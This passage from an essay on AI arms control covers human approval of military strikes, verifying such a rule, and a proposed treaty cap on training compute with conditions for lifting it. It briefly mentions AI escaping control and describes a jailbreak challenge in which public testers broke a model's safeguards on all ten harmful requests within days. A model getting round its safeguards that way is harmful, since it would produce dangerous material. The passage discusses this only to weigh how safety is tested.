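Some people want governments to negotiate while scientists develop the thresholds, tests and verification methods that an agreement would need. Scientists would not have to settle how dangerous AI is before talks begin. The chemical weapons negotiators worked this way, holding trial inspections at real factories during the talks. Fudan University similarly argues that governments should neither wait until AI's problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without common evidence.

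The American and Chinese governments have at least discussed work of this kind. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. If engineers from both countries could agree on how to test whether a model can break into a network, diplomats would have something definite to put in a treaty. Both sides would have to be careful, because a rival can also use a good test of hacking ability to work out what to train for.

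This approach has its own problems. Technical findings can help a negotiation, but they can also upset it, as new American data on underground explosions did in 1959. AI measurements change faster than seismology did. No existing body is clearly suited to the work either. The UN panel cannot prescribe policy or examine military uses, and the safety report makes no specific recommendations. Governments would probably need a new technical group that answered to the parties. That accountability would make the group more useful to negotiators but less independent.

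Working in parallel cannot persuade an unwilling government either. It helps most when governments already want some agreement but cannot write one without a number. Two examples show that not every agreement needs one.

### A rule on human control of weapons

If the United States and China turned the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty, its main article might prohibit either party from beginning a major attack unless an authorized person had approved it.

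The diplomats would first have to decide which military decisions the agreement covers. In his interview Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", then of a "major military operation". The widest wording would require a person to approve even the route of a supply truck, while the narrowest would let a commander have software choose and strike hundreds of small targets in a day, as long as a human had ordered the campaign.

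They would also have to say what counts as approval. If a system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them, the officer has six seconds per target, which meets the wording of the rule but does very little to serve its purpose. A better text would require that the officer have enough time and information to refuse. Researchers could measure how many bad targets people catch in six seconds, or in sixty. Each country's armed forces could run such trials, and the two sides could use the results without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

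Neither government needs much risk science to want a rule like this for nuclear weapons. A leader who lets a machine decide when to launch gives up the most important power of the office, and his own country would suffer the retaliation if the machine was wrong. Any leader would object to that, whether he put the chance of error at one in a hundred or one in a million.

Verification is harder, because satellites can't show whether a person or a program gave an order. As with other weapons, how much that matters depends on what a cheat would gain. A rival that secretly automated its nuclear launch decisions would gain little and run most of the risk itself. If the gain from mutual restraint is 10, the loss to the other side from such cheating might be only 2. Even with a 90 per cent chance of undetected cheating, the expected loss would be 1.8, well below the gain, so the rule is worth having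 without any inspections.

For armed drones the loss might be 30, because a drone that needs no operator can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link and can react faster than a person. The expected loss is then 27, and a government should refuse. These numbers are also invented, but they fit what has happened. The two countries' presidents agreed on nuclear decisions in 2024, but the members of the 1980 convention have still not agreed to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

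The nuclear rule also leaves a gap that science might later show to be serious. Lonergan points out that AI could make a nuclear crisis less stable even if neither country lets AI decide whether to use the weapons, because both are building it into the systems that inform and support military decisions. A president who approves a launch because of a false warning from an AI system has still formally kept control of the decision. Governments could adopt the rule now and deal with warning systems later, when they know more about how those systems fail.

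### A limit on training

A limit on training the most capable models would need much more technical work. Finke considers an agreement among NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single model. Outsiders have some chance of checking computing power, but nobody has defined dangerous capability in a way that a determined company could not get around.

Negotiators would need to set a numerical cap on the size of training runs, but the cap would become less restrictive as developers found ways to train better models with the same chips. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, an assumption chosen only for simplicity, then after five years a training run at the cap would be as effective as one 32 times larger when the treaty began. Finke accepts that a cap would not pause progress, even if it were below what companies commonly use today.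 To hold the danger steady, the parties would have to lower the cap regularly, and they would need trusted measurements of efficiency to know by how much.

Each side might also think the cap favoured the other. The United States has about five times as much computing power in the largest supercomputers as China, so a cap on single training runs would take away part of its advantage. But Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and China might see a cap as a way to freeze that lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan in 1946. A risk assessment would not settle which side the cap favoured, but it could make both sides care less about that if it persuaded them that the danger to themselves was larger than the advantage at stake.

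Some authors have proposed stronger enforcement, in which each party would hold a kind of digital key to the others' AI hardware and could halt their development by withholding it. Finke hopes for something like this but assumes that it will not exist. Without it, a great power would have few material reasons to comply. Its main reason would be concern for its reputation, which is a weak incentive if cheating would give it a decisive lead in AI.

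### Deciding when the limit ends

Governments would also want to know when they could have the benefits of more powerful AI. Finke looked for guidance in eight earlier cases, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty, START I, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None of them specifies when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. They deal mainly with early withdrawal by a single country. The ABM Treaty, for example, had no end date but let either party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States used that clause.

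This is not surprising, because hardly anyone hopes for the day when it will be safe to make nerve gas again. Most people who propose limits on AI do hope that its development can resume. Finke therefore asks what should allow the parties to raise the cap, and judges each possible condition by four standards. It should follow the real level of risk, be easy to check, leave governments enough freedom that they will sign, and have worked in some earlier treaty. The conditions he considers include these:

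| Condition for raising the cap | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it does |
| Approval by a council of experts | It can respond to the danger itself | Governments may disagree with the council and resent its power |
| No serious AI incidents for some time | Governments can draw on existing ways of measuring damage | Someone could cause incidents on purpose, and safety under the cap says little about safety without it |
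| A single international AI project | It ends the race between companies | It needs extraordinary cooperation, and a country whose membership is required could block it |
| Conditions that the parties write later | They have time to learn | They may never agree |

A council of experts would bring agreed science into the treaty at the end instead of the beginning. Much would depend on what governments asked it. They could ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 25 years with and without the cap, but they might weigh the dangers differently from the council and reject its answer. They could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether a model resists every attempt to make it produce harmful material.

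Narrow tests can mislead too. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers. They often succeeded on individual requests, but nobody succeeded on all ten requests in the test. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap for an unsafe system.

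Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years, because nobody can yet write a good condition for raising it. During that time a new organisation would draft the conditions, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would have to accept the draft. If they could not, they might extend the cap for two more years or let it end. He takes the idea of deferring the hard part from the Vienna Convention on ozone, but his cap would apply from the first day.

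Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice. He chose that period because a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. The notice period would need revising if builders got faster. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

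The plan answers the strongest objection to acting early, since a cap that ends by itself is much less of a burden if the danger proves small. But it also lets any government that changes its mind end the cap without withdrawing or cheating. That government could reject every condition the new organisation proposed, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. The parties could instead keep the cap in place until they agreed to raise it, but a government that feared a permanent limit would then be less likely to sign.
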